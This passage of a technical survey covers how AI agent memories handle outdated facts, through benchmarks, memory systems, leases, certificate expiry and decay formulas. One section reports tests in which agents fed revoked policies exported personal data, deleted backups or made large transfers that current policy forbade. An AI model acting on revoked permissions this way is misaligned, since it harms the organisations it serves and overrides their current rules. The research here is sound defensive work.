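| Qwen3.5 27B, full history | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
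| GPT-5.4, full history | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, shortened history | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the plain models, usually noticed a change when asked about it directly. But when a question assumed that the old state still held, the model mostly accepted the assumption. Zep stores a valid time for every fact and still scored below GPT-4o mini without a memory system. That comparison slightly favours the plain model, since the researchers had cut unrelated conversations to fit its history into the prompt. Zep would probably do better with a stronger model, but this result doesn't suggest that its dates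 helped.

### Evidence that was found and not used

Chao and colleagues examined where LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, went wrong. Its search found the new evidence for 77.5% of the noticing and resisting questions and 67.8% of the acting questions. Even with that evidence in the prompt, the model failed 56.1% of the noticing questions, 99.0% of the resisting questions and 78.6% of the acting questions.

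The trouble had started when LightMem stored the new statement. It looked up the three most similar entries, which included the old statement in 60.5% of cases, but the model marked only 3.3% of those old statements for an update. Both statements then stayed in memory with equal standing, and which one the model used often depended on how the question was worded. In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The model correctly answered no when asked whether the user still lived in Seattle. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it began with advice about Seattle, because the old entry ranked first in the search results and the best entry about Austin ranked tenth.

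*TRACE* gives an example in which a model identified a change and rejected a false premise but still failed to act on the change. A user who had always been asleep by 10:30 p.m. took an evening job and began getting home after midnight. The user's landlord then offered $100 off the rent for locking a gate at 10:15 every night. The model's answer discussed whether the courtyard was safe after dark but didn't mention that the user would be at work.

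*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) explains that such errors are hard to catch by checking the answer, because the answer may not state the assumption it relies on. For example, a commuting plan can recommend a quiet route along the river without stating that the user can cycle. When GPT-5.5 was used to list the assumptions in draft answers, it identified the outdated one in 88% of the answers to noticing questions and all of the answers to resisting questions, but only 38% of the answers to acting questions.

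### CUPMEM's review of old memories

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, reviews old memories whenever a new conversation arrives:

1. A language model extracts what the conversation implies about the user's present situation. It files each item in a fixed scheme of ten areas, such as "health and mobility" and "routine and transport", each divided into slots.
2. The program compares the item with existing entries in the same slot and adds, refines or replaces them.
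3. The model predicts which other areas the change could affect. For a broken leg, these would include transport.
4. The model reviews older entries in those areas, along with a limited number from elsewhere. It keeps each entry, marks it as stale, replaces it, or marks its slot as "unknown".

The "unknown" status is for cases where the old value is no longer safe to use but nothing establishes a new one. The broken leg rules out cycling, but the user might now take the bus, get a lift or work from home. A bitemporal table could end the cycling row without adding a successor, but a search for the current commute would then find nothing, just as if the user had never mentioned one. CUPMEM's marker records that an earlier default existed and that the program must not rely on it. Before answering, the program also checks whether the question assumes something that the memory lists as outdated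 or unknown.

CUPMEM scored 68.0% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 8.7% for the model alone, and it resisted about three quarters of the false premises. It scored only 32% and 43% on acting on changes unprompted, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same researchers built CUPMEM and the benchmark. They designed CUPMEM's scheme without using the test scenarios, but both the scheme and the benchmark's list of topics include home city, weather and commuting method. The scheme would probably fit conversations about less predictable subjects less well.

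*TRACE* reports a later test by other researchers, who ran CUPMEM on 60 of the knock-on scenarios with Qwen3.5 122B, a larger model. It scored 80.6% overall and 75% on acting, so much of the original weakness may have come from GPT-4o mini. However, with its review step, CUPMEM used about two million tokens per scenario, roughly nine times as many as a memory without that step.

### Tests with other models and methods

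*TRACE* also rebuilds MemStrata, the system that replaces an old fact when a new one has the same subject and relation. It compares MemStrata with an unmodified memory and with its own method on all 200 knock-on scenarios. In the paper's version of the test, one agent hears the old statement, leaves its team, and returns to answer the questions after its teammates have processed the later conversations.

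| Model | Unmodified memory | MemStrata | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 28.3% | 28.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 64.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.1% | 26.0% | 54.4% |

MemStrata's rule made little difference with two models and lowered the score with the third. This is expected, since the rule acts only on matching keys. The paper omits a more detailed breakdown of MemStrata's scores because the data contain inconsistencies, so the small differences deserve little weight.

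TRACE's method first scans later events for any that might undermine an older memory, then has a model check each pair of event and memory. With Qwen, the scan proposed 5,610 pairs, and the check accepted 385. Without this search for implicit changes, the score fell from 52.3% to 26.5%, slightly below the unmodified memory's score. The answering model mattered even more than the method, since Gemini 3 Flash did better with the unmodified memory than either of the other models did with TRACE.

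Sun and He instead check the answer before the user sees it. Their program, StateAuditor, lists what has changed about the user and tests the draft against each change, including changes the draft doesn't mention. On the full benchmark with Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the score from 39.5% to 73.6%. Scores on the acting questions rose from 63.5% to 80.5% for same-attribute conflicts and from 49.0% to 75.5% for knock-on conflicts.

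Dates can rule out that one statement in memory replaced another, but they can't establish that it did. Before StateAuditor corrects a draft because of a proposed change, ordinary code checks that the quotations for the old and new statements both exist in memory and that the new one is later. Sun and He tested this check on 900 proposals with reversed dates, invented quotations or similar faults, and it rejected all of them. It also accepted all 290 proposals in which the quotations were genuine and in the right order but the later statement did not replace the earlier one.

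### The cost of guessing

A system that looks for unannounced changes will sometimes find one that never happened. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) reports data on how often life events change what people want. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described experiences they had planned. For each experience, they rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that discarded related preferences after every such event would therefore usually be wrong, at least about large shifts.

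Li and colleagues used these data to simulate 360 users over six months. One user prefers Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct frameworks, but doesn't mention the change. The test has 4,245 multiple-choice questions, and when a preference has changed, the old one is usually among the five options. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. When they made mistakes, all 25 tended to choose the outdated option. They did so even when the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, so a recent record time doesn't guarantee that a preference is current.

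Two of the newest models did no better when given only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. They could use the new preference once they were told about it. The questions may be part of the difficulty, because a promotion alone doesn't show how somebody wants to discuss philosophy. In some histories the user expresses the new preference later, but in the others "unknown" would be a more reasonable answer than any of the five options.

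Sun and He measured the harm from false alarms more directly, with test cases in which nothing had changed. StateAuditor wrongly treated a memory as outdated in at most 5% of cases of any type. But it rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add a question asking the user to confirm something, and the models that graded these questions rated 56% to 94% of them unnecessary. A version that only corrected errors is the better choice for most assistants, because it rewrote just 3% of the answers and scored 72.3% on STALE, close to the full version's 73.6%.

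*PACMI* describes a more cautious way to handle claims that depend on a changed fact. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the program marks the old address as superseded and follows stored links to the claims it supported. It labels those claims "needs verification", which lowers their rank in searches without removing them. The idea comes from truth maintenance systems, which researchers developed in the 1970s to withdraw conclusions when their premises fail. Without this step, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

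The test supplied the links in advance, so it doesn't show that a program can find them. An agent can record some links itself. For example, if it saves a list of restaurants because the user lives in Sydney, it can note that reason with the list. But nobody would think to record some other links, such as that a broken leg would affect the user's commute.

### Preferences with more than one valid value

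So far, each attribute has had one correct value at a time. Suppose a user asks for an aisle seat on an overnight flight and, a month later, for a window seat on a short daytime one. Both preferences still hold, but a memory with the single key "seat preference" would wrongly record an end date for the first when it stored the second. The user would then get a window seat on the next overnight flight.

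*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a conditional conflict, as distinct from a dynamic conflict, in which a true update replaces an old value, and a static conflict, in which a later statement is false and should not replace anything. Six memory systems had different strengths across the three types, so a system that handles updates well may not handle conditions well. A developer can put the condition in the key, as in "seat preference on overnight flights". But the program must then recognise the condition even when the user leaves it out, and narrow keys make it easier to miss a real change.

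In other cases, the memory can't settle which value applies. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built 541 such cases, called TANGLE, of three types:

- A preference depends on a context that the question leaves out.
- A habit keeps starting and stopping.
- Sources disagree, and nobody has established which has authority. In one case, a written policy on insurance claims conflicts with an exception that somebody granted verbally.

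Valid time can accurately describe the history of an unstable habit. If a user takes up running every January and gives it up by March, the table can hold one row for each attempt. But the lack of an end date on the latest row is a poor reason to book a race in June, since every earlier attempt ended within weeks.

Graders scored five models' answers from 0 to 20 on whether they recognised the conflict, explained it, showed suitable confidence, asked useful questions and stayed faithful to the memory. Even with all the relevant memories in the prompt, no model's average reached 15. The models did worst on unstable habits, averaging 10 to 11. They scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness to the memory, but about 1 or less for suitable confidence and for useful questions. They described a habit that had failed repeatedly and then recommended a plan as though it would last.

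Simple rules don't solve this. Taking the latest value always produces an answer, even when the habit hasn't settled. A majority vote among memories was tied in 28.0% of the context-dependent cases, and a program that looked for opposing words detected only 18.1% of the conflicts. The scoring rewards caution, so a rule that always picks one value was bound to score badly, but the ties and missed conflicts are failures under any scoring.

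Memory systems can also lose part of a conflict before it reaches the model. If only the aisle seat is stored, the model has no information that would prompt a question about the flight. When Yang and colleagues had four systems extract memories from conversations, Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model choose how to handle the conflict before writing its answer. It can commit to one value, give advice for each condition, ask the user, verify a source, postpone the decision or suggest a trial that is easy to undo. This improved how well Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o matched their advice to the evidence, but made little overall difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

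### Storing an inferred end

A valid-time field can't hold an end date that nobody has inferred. In the cyclist's case, a person or a model has to connect the leg with the bicycle before the database has an end date to store.

The inferred change may not have an exact date either. The user broke the leg the day before mentioning it, so the cycling stopped on the day of the break. The mention of utilities in Portland shows only that the user left Seattle sometime between two conversations. If the program records the date of the second conversation as the end of the user's time in Seattle, it may later give the wrong answer about where the user lived in the weeks before that conversation.

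The change may also be temporary. STALE uses a model to estimate how long each new situation would last, and sets its questions within that period. The benchmark therefore never tests whether an assistant suggests the bicycle again after the leg has healed. An expiry date on the injury record could prompt the assistant to check, but somebody would have to estimate the recovery time.

A program can allow for these uncertainties by storing the inference as a separate entry, with its own record time and a link to the message about the leg. The original row about cycling stays unchanged, and searches treat the commute as unknown while the inference is active. If the user later mentions riding to work, the program can end the inference's valid time. If the inference was wrong from the start, perhaps because the leg belonged to the user's brother, the program can end its record time instead, and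 the table will show that the user never stopped cycling.

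## Expiry dates and decay

If a user stops cycling because of a broken leg, an assistant can work this out only if the user mentions the injury. Often an agent gets no such clue. For example, a manager might lower the refund limit in June on a settings page that the support agent never reads. In December, the agent's memory would still list the $200 limit reported on 15 March. To guard against this, a developer can give the memory an expiry, a preset time after which the agent must confirm it again before using it.

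### Four ways to limit a memory's life

| Method | Example | Which time it uses | When the limit is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known end date | A deputy may approve refunds until 30 June | Valid time | The fact has ended |
| Time to live | Somebody must confirm the refund limit every 30 days | Record time of the last confirmation | The fact may still hold, but the evidence is too old |
| Lease | The settings system promises not to change the limit for ten seconds without the agent's approval | Both: the term runs from the grant, and the promise covers valid time | The agent has to renew the lease |
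| Decay | Older memories gradually lose rank in searches | Usually record time | There is no fixed limit |

Only the known end date describes a change in the world. When a time to live runs out, nobody has learned that the refund limit changed, so the program should leave the row's valid time open and only stop the agent from relying on the row. One extra column, for the date of the last confirmation, is enough to do this. If a manager confirms the $200 limit on 20 April, the program enters that date in the column, and the limit's valid time still starts on 8 March.

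### Leases on cached files

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a method for workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. The server grants a lease with each file, for example for ten seconds. During that time, the workstation can reopen its copy without checking with the server, provided it also holds a lease on the file's permissions. Once the file's lease runs out, it has to check again. A change to the file has to wait until every leaseholder approves or the leases run out, so a crashed workstation can delay the change by ten seconds at most.

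Longer leases need fewer checks with the server. If a workstation reads R times per second and the lease lasts t seconds, the number of checks falls to about 1/(1 + Rt) of what it would be without leases. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second on their system, so a ten-second lease removes about 90% of the checks. Total server traffic was then 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. The method depends on reasonably accurate clocks, because a workstation whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server.

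The internet's domain name system uses a time to live instead. A name server sends each address with a limit on how long other computers may keep it, but the domain's owner can change the address before that time is up. Other computers may then use the outdated address until the limit expires, an error that a lease would prevent.

An agent could hold a lease on a refund limit if the settings system supported leases. Most managers would accept a ten-second wait to change the limit, but a manager trying to stop a fraud can't wait a day for a lease to run out. Leases don't suit preferences, since no user will ask an assistant's approval before switching airlines, so a time to live is the practical choice for them.

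Gray and Cheriton also describe a file system that relied on notices of change, as most agent memories do. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it updated the file anyway, and the workstation might keep using the old version. The designers limited how long this could last by making each workstation check in with the server every ten minutes.

### Why web certificates now expire sooner

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it uses a certificate to check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. To create the certificate, an issuer checks who controls the domain name, then signs a statement that links the name to the key. In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) treat the certificate as a cached fact that can become outdated. For example, a company that sells a domain name may still hold a valid certificate and could impersonate the new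 owner until that certificate expires. For 2016 to 2023, the researchers found over nine million certificates that someone other than the domain's owner could have abused in this or similar ways.

The issuer can revoke such a certificate, but the browser has to find out. According to Ma and colleagues, Chrome and Edge did not check ordinary website certificates for revocation. Other programs often accepted a certificate if the check got no answer, so an attacker who controlled the connection could block the check. A browser can enforce expiry without receiving a message, because the certificate contains its end date and the browser has a clock. When Ma and colleagues simulated cutting the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 90, the number of stale certificates fell by between 42% and 70%, which they call an optimistic estimate.

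The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) made shorter certificate lifetimes an industry rule. The Forum brings together certificate issuers and browser makers, and no member voted against the ballot. It argues that a certificate describes reality when it is issued and becomes less likely to be accurate over time. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. DigiCert, a large issuer, lists a cut to 100 days on 15 March 2027, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives the limit as 47 days from 15 March 2029.

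The ballot also shortened how long an issuer may reuse a check of who controls the domain. The CA/Browser Forum (2026) gives the current limit as 200 days. An issuer can therefore rely on a 200-day-old check for a certificate that lasts another 200 days, so the evidence may be 400 days old when the certificate expires. Under the 2029 rules, which allow reuse for 10 days, the maximum age will be 57 days.

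Agent memories have the same problem whenever a program copies them. If the support agent includes the $200 limit in a summary of its work, the summary has a new date, but the limit still comes from the report of 15 March. The time to live should run from the date of that report, and copying or retrieving the memory should not count as confirming it.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, also offers certificates that last 160 hours. These omit the addresses a browser would need to check for revocation, so they rely on expiry instead. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) explains that certificates for IP addresses must be short-lived because IP addresses change hands more often than domain names. The short term is optional for domain names because not every website has automated its renewals.

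### How many uses will be stale

A developer can estimate what a given time to live achieves. Suppose a fact is equally likely to change on any day, at an average rate of r changes per day. The probability that it has changed by t days after the last confirmation is 1 − exp(−rt). If the agent's uses fall evenly over a lifetime of T days, the share of stale uses is the average of this probability:

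(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − exp(−rt)) dt = 1 − (1 − exp(−rT))/(rT)

For a fact that changes every 100 days on average, with no changes reported, this gives:

| Lifetime | Confirmations per year | Stale uses, average | Stale uses at the end of the lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 7 days | 52 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 30 days | 12 | 13.6% | 25.9% |
| 90 days | 4 | 34.1% | 59.3% |
| 365 days | 1 | 73.3% | 97.4% |

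For short lifetimes the average is close to rT/2, so halving the lifetime halves the errors and doubles the number of checks. If a check costs c, the agent uses the fact u times a day and each stale use costs L, the daily cost is about c/T + uLrT/2. It is lowest at

T = √(2c/(uLr)).

A refund limit might change every 100 days. If a check costs $1, the agent makes ten refunds a day, and a refund under an outdated limit costs $20 on average, the best lifetime for the stored limit is one day. For someone who flies every week, being interrupted to confirm an airline preference might cost $5 in time and annoyance, and a wrong booking might cost $50. If the preference changes every 1,000 days, the best lifetime is about 37 days. Where a program can look up the current value at almost no cost, the best lifetime is close to zero, so the agent should check every time it acts.

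Reporting changes to the memory reduces the need for expiry. If 90% of changes to the refund limit reach the memory promptly, only the other 10% can leave it out of date, so r falls from 1/100 to 1/1,000. With a 30-day lifetime, about 1.5% of uses are then stale instead of 13.6%.

The rate is hard to estimate. A bitemporal table shows how often a fact has changed, but it omits changes that nobody reported, so the estimate will be too low. Many facts also change on particular dates, such as the start of a financial year. People may ask about a fact more often just when it has changed, as when customers look up a shop's opening hours before a public holiday. This would make the share of stale uses higher than the formula predicts.

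### Decay by age

A gentler approach is to let a memory fade. The search multiplies or adds to each memory's similarity score a term that shrinks with age, so newer memories rank higher. *FadeMem* describes a detailed version in which each memory has a strength

v(t) = v(0) · exp(−λtᵝ),

where t is its age in days. Important memories go into a long-term layer with β = 0.8, and the rest into a short-term layer with β = 1.2. With the base rate of λ = 0.1, a memory loses half its strength in about 11 days in the long-term layer and 5 in the short-term one. Greater importance lowers λ and slows the loss. The program calculates importance from the memory's relevance to recent conversation, how often the agent retrieves it, and its age. It deletes memories that become too weak.

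This saves space. After 30 simulated days, the system still had 82.1% of critical facts, such as the user's preferences and constraints, using 55% of the storage, while Mem0 kept 78.4% with full storage. But these figures measure whether a fact survived, not whether it was still true. Losing 18% of a user's constraints in a month would also be dangerous if an allergy was among those lost.

In *FadeMem*, each retrieval makes a memory stronger. An agent that looks up port 8000 every day would therefore strengthen that memory, even if the service had moved weeks ago. A contradictory report would weaken it, but expiry is meant for cases where no such report arrives.

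A memory's age is a poor guide to whether it is still valid, because facts change at different rates. Suppose a user's allergy changes once every 50 years on average, and the room for a team's daily meeting changes every ten days. An allergy recorded two years ago then has a 96% chance of still being correct, compared with 74% for a room recorded three days ago. A search that favours recent memories would rank the room above the allergy. Sorting by date did help on StaleBench, where it was used to choose between versions of the same fact.

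Lowering a memory's rank also has no effect when the search finds no other memory to rank above it. If the old refund limit is the only memory about refunds, it will come first however much its score has decayed.

### Decay rates for different kinds of fact

*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) gives each kind of fact its own decay rate. A language model sorts facts into eleven categories, with half-lives from 4 days for logistics (such as a flight tomorrow morning) to 19 days for identity (such as the user's employer). The system also uses keys to close values that have been replaced, and it stores the dates of events.

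The 19-day half-life for facts about a person's employer is much shorter than people usually stay in a job, because the researchers chose the decay rates to balance the search results. In an earlier version, the slowest and fastest rates differed by a factor of 800, and facts about identity filled 64% of the top five places regardless of the question. Compressing the range to a factor of about five solved this, but the rates no longer indicate how long a fact is likely to stay true. After about 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks, the age term is also close to zero for every competing memory, so it no longer distinguishes between them and similarity determines their order again.

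A more basic limitation of decay is that it cannot distinguish upcoming appointments and deadlines from past ones. Mullick and Tüzün state this as a theorem. Two memory stores can each contain a dentist's appointment and one unrelated memory, with identical texts, ages, categories and similarity scores, and differ only in whether the appointment is still ahead or already past. A search for upcoming obligations should rank the appointment first if it is ahead and last if it is past. A scorer that ignores event dates returns the same order for both stores, so it must get one wrong. If the two cases are equally common, its error rate is at least 50%.

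The proof is sound, but it relies on three assumptions that often fail:

- **Equal odds.** If 90% of stored appointments are in the past, a scorer that always ranks them last is wrong only 10% of the time, although it then misses every upcoming one.
- **Equal age.** An appointment recorded in spring has probably passed by winter, so age does carry some information. Mullick and Tüzün acknowledge that ages differ in practice, and show that small differences may not be enough to change the ranking.
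- **Identical text.** If the memory reads "dentist on 14 March 2026", a program or model can compare that date with today's. The theorem fits "dentist tomorrow" much better.

No choice of decay rate can replace a missing event date. The same paper shows that a score that only falls with age can't make a deadline more prominent as it approaches. The paper's own score rises slowly until the event and drops sharply afterwards. In a bitemporal store, an appointment's valid time ends on the event date.

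### Measured effects on errors

Mullick and Tüzün tested their system on 516 questions about 40 invented users, whose conversations cover 18 simulated months. On the 75 questions about expired arrangements, the system retrieved suitable memories 88% of the time, compared with 65% for Mem0. The two systems differ in many other ways, so expiry may account for only part of this gap.

They also removed parts of a second version, built on Graphiti. In the table, routing means an extra search within the category the question seems to concern.

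| Version | Suitable memories retrieved | Outdated memories retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73% | 8% |
| Without routing | 67% | 10% |
| Without decay rates by category | 66% | 16% |
| One decay rate, no routing | 61% | 18% |

Separate decay rates therefore halved the share of outdated results. But another test suggests they matter less for the final answer. The researchers kept the keys, event dates and retractions, removed the categories and ranked everything by similarity alone. The number of correct answers didn't change significantly, but the share of answers with made-up content rose from 12.0% to 24.2%, because the full system declined to answer more often.

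Event dates had little influence on most questions. Deleting 10% of them, or shifting them by a week, left the top ten results almost unchanged, whereas errors in 10% of the keys changed them considerably. On 280 questions from BEAM, which other researchers built, the system answered 131 correctly with all its mechanisms on and 135 with them off. The score was lower with them on mainly because overly broad keys had closed values that were still current, so this result is weak evidence against expiry.

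Language models graded all these answers, and no person checked the grades. The tests also covered only retrieval and answers, not actions such as booking, paying or changing something, so they don't show how many wrong actions an expiry date would prevent.

### Choosing a lifetime

Without such measurements, a developer has to reason from how often a fact changes, how much work a check takes and how much harm an error does. The rates below are guesses, and the last column shows the formula's results for them, assuming no changes are reported.

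| Kind of fact | Average time between changes | Suggested limit | Stale uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment, booking or temporary permission | has a known end | the end date itself | none, if the date is right |
| Permission to move large sums | unpredictable | no reliance on memory; check before each transfer | depends on the check |
| Refund limit | 100 days | 1 day | 0.5% |
| Port number or other setting | 200 days | 1 day, or read the configuration file each session | 0.2% |
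| Preferred airline | 1,000 days | 30 days | 1.5% |
| Home address | 5 years | 180 days, and confirm before sending anything valuable | 4.8% |
| Injury or other temporary condition | weeks or months | the expected recovery date, then ask | depends on the estimate |
| Allergy | decades | none | very low |

The developer also has to decide what happens when a memory has expired and nobody is available to confirm it. An agent with an expired refund limit can hold the refund until a manager replies, though the customer has to wait. Wrongly expiring an allergy is far more dangerous than keeping an outdated one. If the agent asks whether the user is still allergic to peanuts and gets no answer, it should keep treating the user as allergic.

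## Whether outdated records are withheld when memory is read

An end date protects an agent only if it affects what the model reads. On 16 March, the shop's memory still contains the $500 refund limit, with an end date of 8 March, along with the current limit of $200. If a customer asks for $400 back, a search may return both limits, and the program may paste them into the prompt without their dates. Recording the change then hasn't helped the model. A memory system that marks a fact as ended when it writes to memory must also keep that fact out of the prompt when it reads from memory.

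### Revoked policies in five memory systems

Shen and colleagues measured how often ended records reach an agent and change what it does. They loaded five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee) with a revoked company policy and its replacement. An agent then received an ordinary request with the search results, and chose between a safe action and one that only the old policy allowed. The nine scenarios included exporting personal data to a vendor, deleting backups after a suspected breach, and the million-dollar transfer mentioned earlier. Nine models faced each scenario ten times, for a total of 810 trials per system configuration.

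In the main test, the researchers wrote an old policy and its replacement directly into each store and marked the old one as ended where the format allowed it. They left out Zep, whose interface can't store a fact as already revoked. LangMem and cognee deleted the old policy, and Mem0 kept it out of search results by default. Graphiti returned it, and so did Mem0 with its filter switched off. In these two configurations, the old policy ranked above its replacement in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials.

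The researchers repeated these trials with several defences:

| Defence | Trials with the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check of the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes ended records from the search | 0% |
| Filter and instruction together | 0% |

The check of the chosen action used information that it would not have in practice, because the researchers specified which policies were revoked. In a separate test with decoy tools, agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs both with and without a check that refused dangerous shell commands, compared with 8 runs when the filter removed the old policy.

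The two Mem0 configurations provide the clearest evidence that the filter prevented unsafe actions, since they used the same data and differed only in whether the filter was on. Switching it off raised the number of model and scenario combinations with unsafe actions from 0 to 39 out of 81.

All nine models took the unsafe action in some trials, ranging from 15.0% of trials for Grok 4 Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. The instruction to disregard superseded facts didn't help GLM-5.2, and Gemma 3 27B did slightly worse with it. Even a more capable model couldn't tell which of two undated policies was in force, though it might be more cautious.

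The rates also varied widely between scenarios. In four of them, the prompt contained no other reason to avoid the unsafe action, and agents took it in 81.0% of trials. In the other five, the system prompt explicitly prohibited it, and the rate was 12.9%. Most of those violations came from the scenario about deleting backups, where the prohibition had an exception and the old policy included a statement that it took precedence. The million-dollar transfer went through in only 3.9% of trials. The two groups differ in more than the prohibition, so comparing their rates doesn't show how much a prohibition helps.

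### How a revocation fails to reach the agent

An agent's memory usually has to detect a revocation from ordinary text. Shen and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the test, in which they told each system in plain text that the policy had changed. The systems failed in three ways.

The memory systems often didn't record that a policy had been revoked. In all nine scenarios, Mem0, LangMem and cognee stored both the old and new policies without marking the old one as revoked. Graphiti marked it in four scenarios and Zep in six. A filter can only remove marked records, so the perfect result in the main test depended on the researchers supplying the marks.

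Zep's Community Edition recorded revocations but did not pass them on to the application, so the application couldn't filter by them. According to Zep's *Facts*, the company's current service does pass them on, in the date range it gives with each fact. Zep's *Searching the Graph* lists date filters for searches of facts, but a developer has to request them.

Graphiti passed the mark to the application with the record, but its default search did not filter by it. This is the easiest failure to fix, because the developer only has to add a condition to the search.

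That condition should compare the end date with the current time rather than remove every record that has an end date. For example, a deputy's permission to approve refunds until 30 June has an end date from the start but is valid in May.

### A guard between the agent and its memory

Shen and colleagues also built a guard for systems whose own marks are missing or hidden. It intercepts the search results and removes records that carry a mark of revocation. It then compares the remaining records in pairs and treats two as conflicting if both of these conditions hold:

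- They have at least 45% of their content words in common, measured against the shorter record.
- They contain opposite terms, entirely different numbers, or different counts of words such as "not".

If the guard has dates for both records, it withholds the older one. Otherwise it keeps both and reports a conflict. It stops withholding conflicting records once it has withheld 60% of the results, because that many conflicts would more likely come from a faulty comparison.

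When conflicting records had no dates, an earlier version kept the one that ranked higher in search. On one system it withheld the current policy, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%.

Where the store had marked the old policy, the guard matched the filter's perfect result, as one would expect, since it reads the same marks. The second version of the test is more informative, because there the guard often had to find the conflict itself:

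| System | Unsafe actions in 810 trials, for comparison | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, two configurations | 5 and 24 (with the store's filter) | 0 and 0 |
| Zep | 364 (no defence) | 315 |
| cognee | 44 (no defence) | 53 |
| Graphiti | 81 (no defence) | 83 |

The guard helped with Mem0 but helped little with the other systems. On Zep, it caught only 4 of 14 revoked records, because Zep had split each policy into several facts and marked only some of those facts as ended.

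The guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records in this version of the test, compared with none of 136 when the researchers had written the policies directly. This can happen when two records share most of their words but contain different numbers. "The support agent may refund up to $200" conflicts with the old limit of $500, and the guard correctly withholds the older record. But "the sales agent may refund up to $2,000" is also worded much like the support agent's limit, so the guard would withhold whichever of the two is older, although both are in force. This is the false merge described earlier, except that the guard leaves the store unchanged and returns each withheld record separately with a reason.

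### Graphiti with and without its own marks

Murshed tested Graphiti on 150 of the changing Wikidata facts in StaleBench. The test contained 179 replacements of one value by another, and Graphiti's write path ended 157 facts. That is a much better rate than the four out of nine policies above, probably because StaleBench's statements are short and follow templates.

The default search then returned ended and valid facts together, and for 96 of the 150 questions it ranked an ended fact above a valid one. Murshed took the same search results and moved the facts that Graphiti itself considered valid to the top. The last two columns show how often Qwen2.5 14B, a small language model, answered correctly from the first five results:

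| Order of the results | Current value first, full names | Current value first, short names | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Graphiti returned them | 34.7% | 18.0% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Valid facts first | 83.3% | 64.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |

Graphiti's default search put the current value first less often than a plain similarity search of the same statements, which did so 46.0% of the time with full names. Graphiti had detected changes, but its default search discarded most of what it had detected, so a developer who measured only that search might conclude that Graphiti can't detect changes. The results were similar when GLM-4.6 replaced Qwen as the model that decides which facts have ended. The current value then came first for 34.7% of the questions with the default search and 86.0% when valid facts were placed first.

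### The same first result, with different answers

Putting the current fact first may not be enough if old versions remain further down. To measure their effect, Murshed compared two methods of producing the five results for all 468 test questions. Both identify the subject of the question and put the newest statement about it first, so their first results matched on every question. One method had removed old versions when it stored new ones, while the other kept every version, so old ones filled some of its remaining places.

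Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6 answered from these results, with and without the year of each statement:

| Results given to the model | Qwen, no years | Qwen, with years | GLM, no years | GLM, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old versions removed | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Old versions below the current one | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| Plain similarity search | 55.8% | 95.9% | 61.1% | 95.7% |

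When no years were shown, the old versions lowered Qwen's accuracy by 65.6 percentage points and GLM's by 29.5. The top result can't explain the drop, because it was always the same under both methods. A developer who checks only whether the top result is current would therefore rate the methods as equal. One who checks whether the current value is anywhere in the top five would prefer the method that keeps old versions, because it never omits the current value.

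Qwen did worse with the current statement at the top than with plain search. Murshed traced this to the order of the statements by giving the models short prompts with known contents. Qwen answered 99.1% of questions correctly from the current statement alone. Its accuracy fell to 31.4% when an old statement came after the current one, and to 85.0% when the old statement came before it. Qwen evidently tended to use whichever statement came last, closest to the question. GLM scored 59.2% and 63.7% in the two orders, so the old statement lowered its accuracy in both positions.

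Sorting results from newest to oldest can therefore make answers worse. Sorting the two most similar results this way roughly doubled the share of questions with the current value first, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. Reversing the results so that the best match came last raised it to 70.3%. When the store kept only one version of each fact, reversing the order changed no answers.

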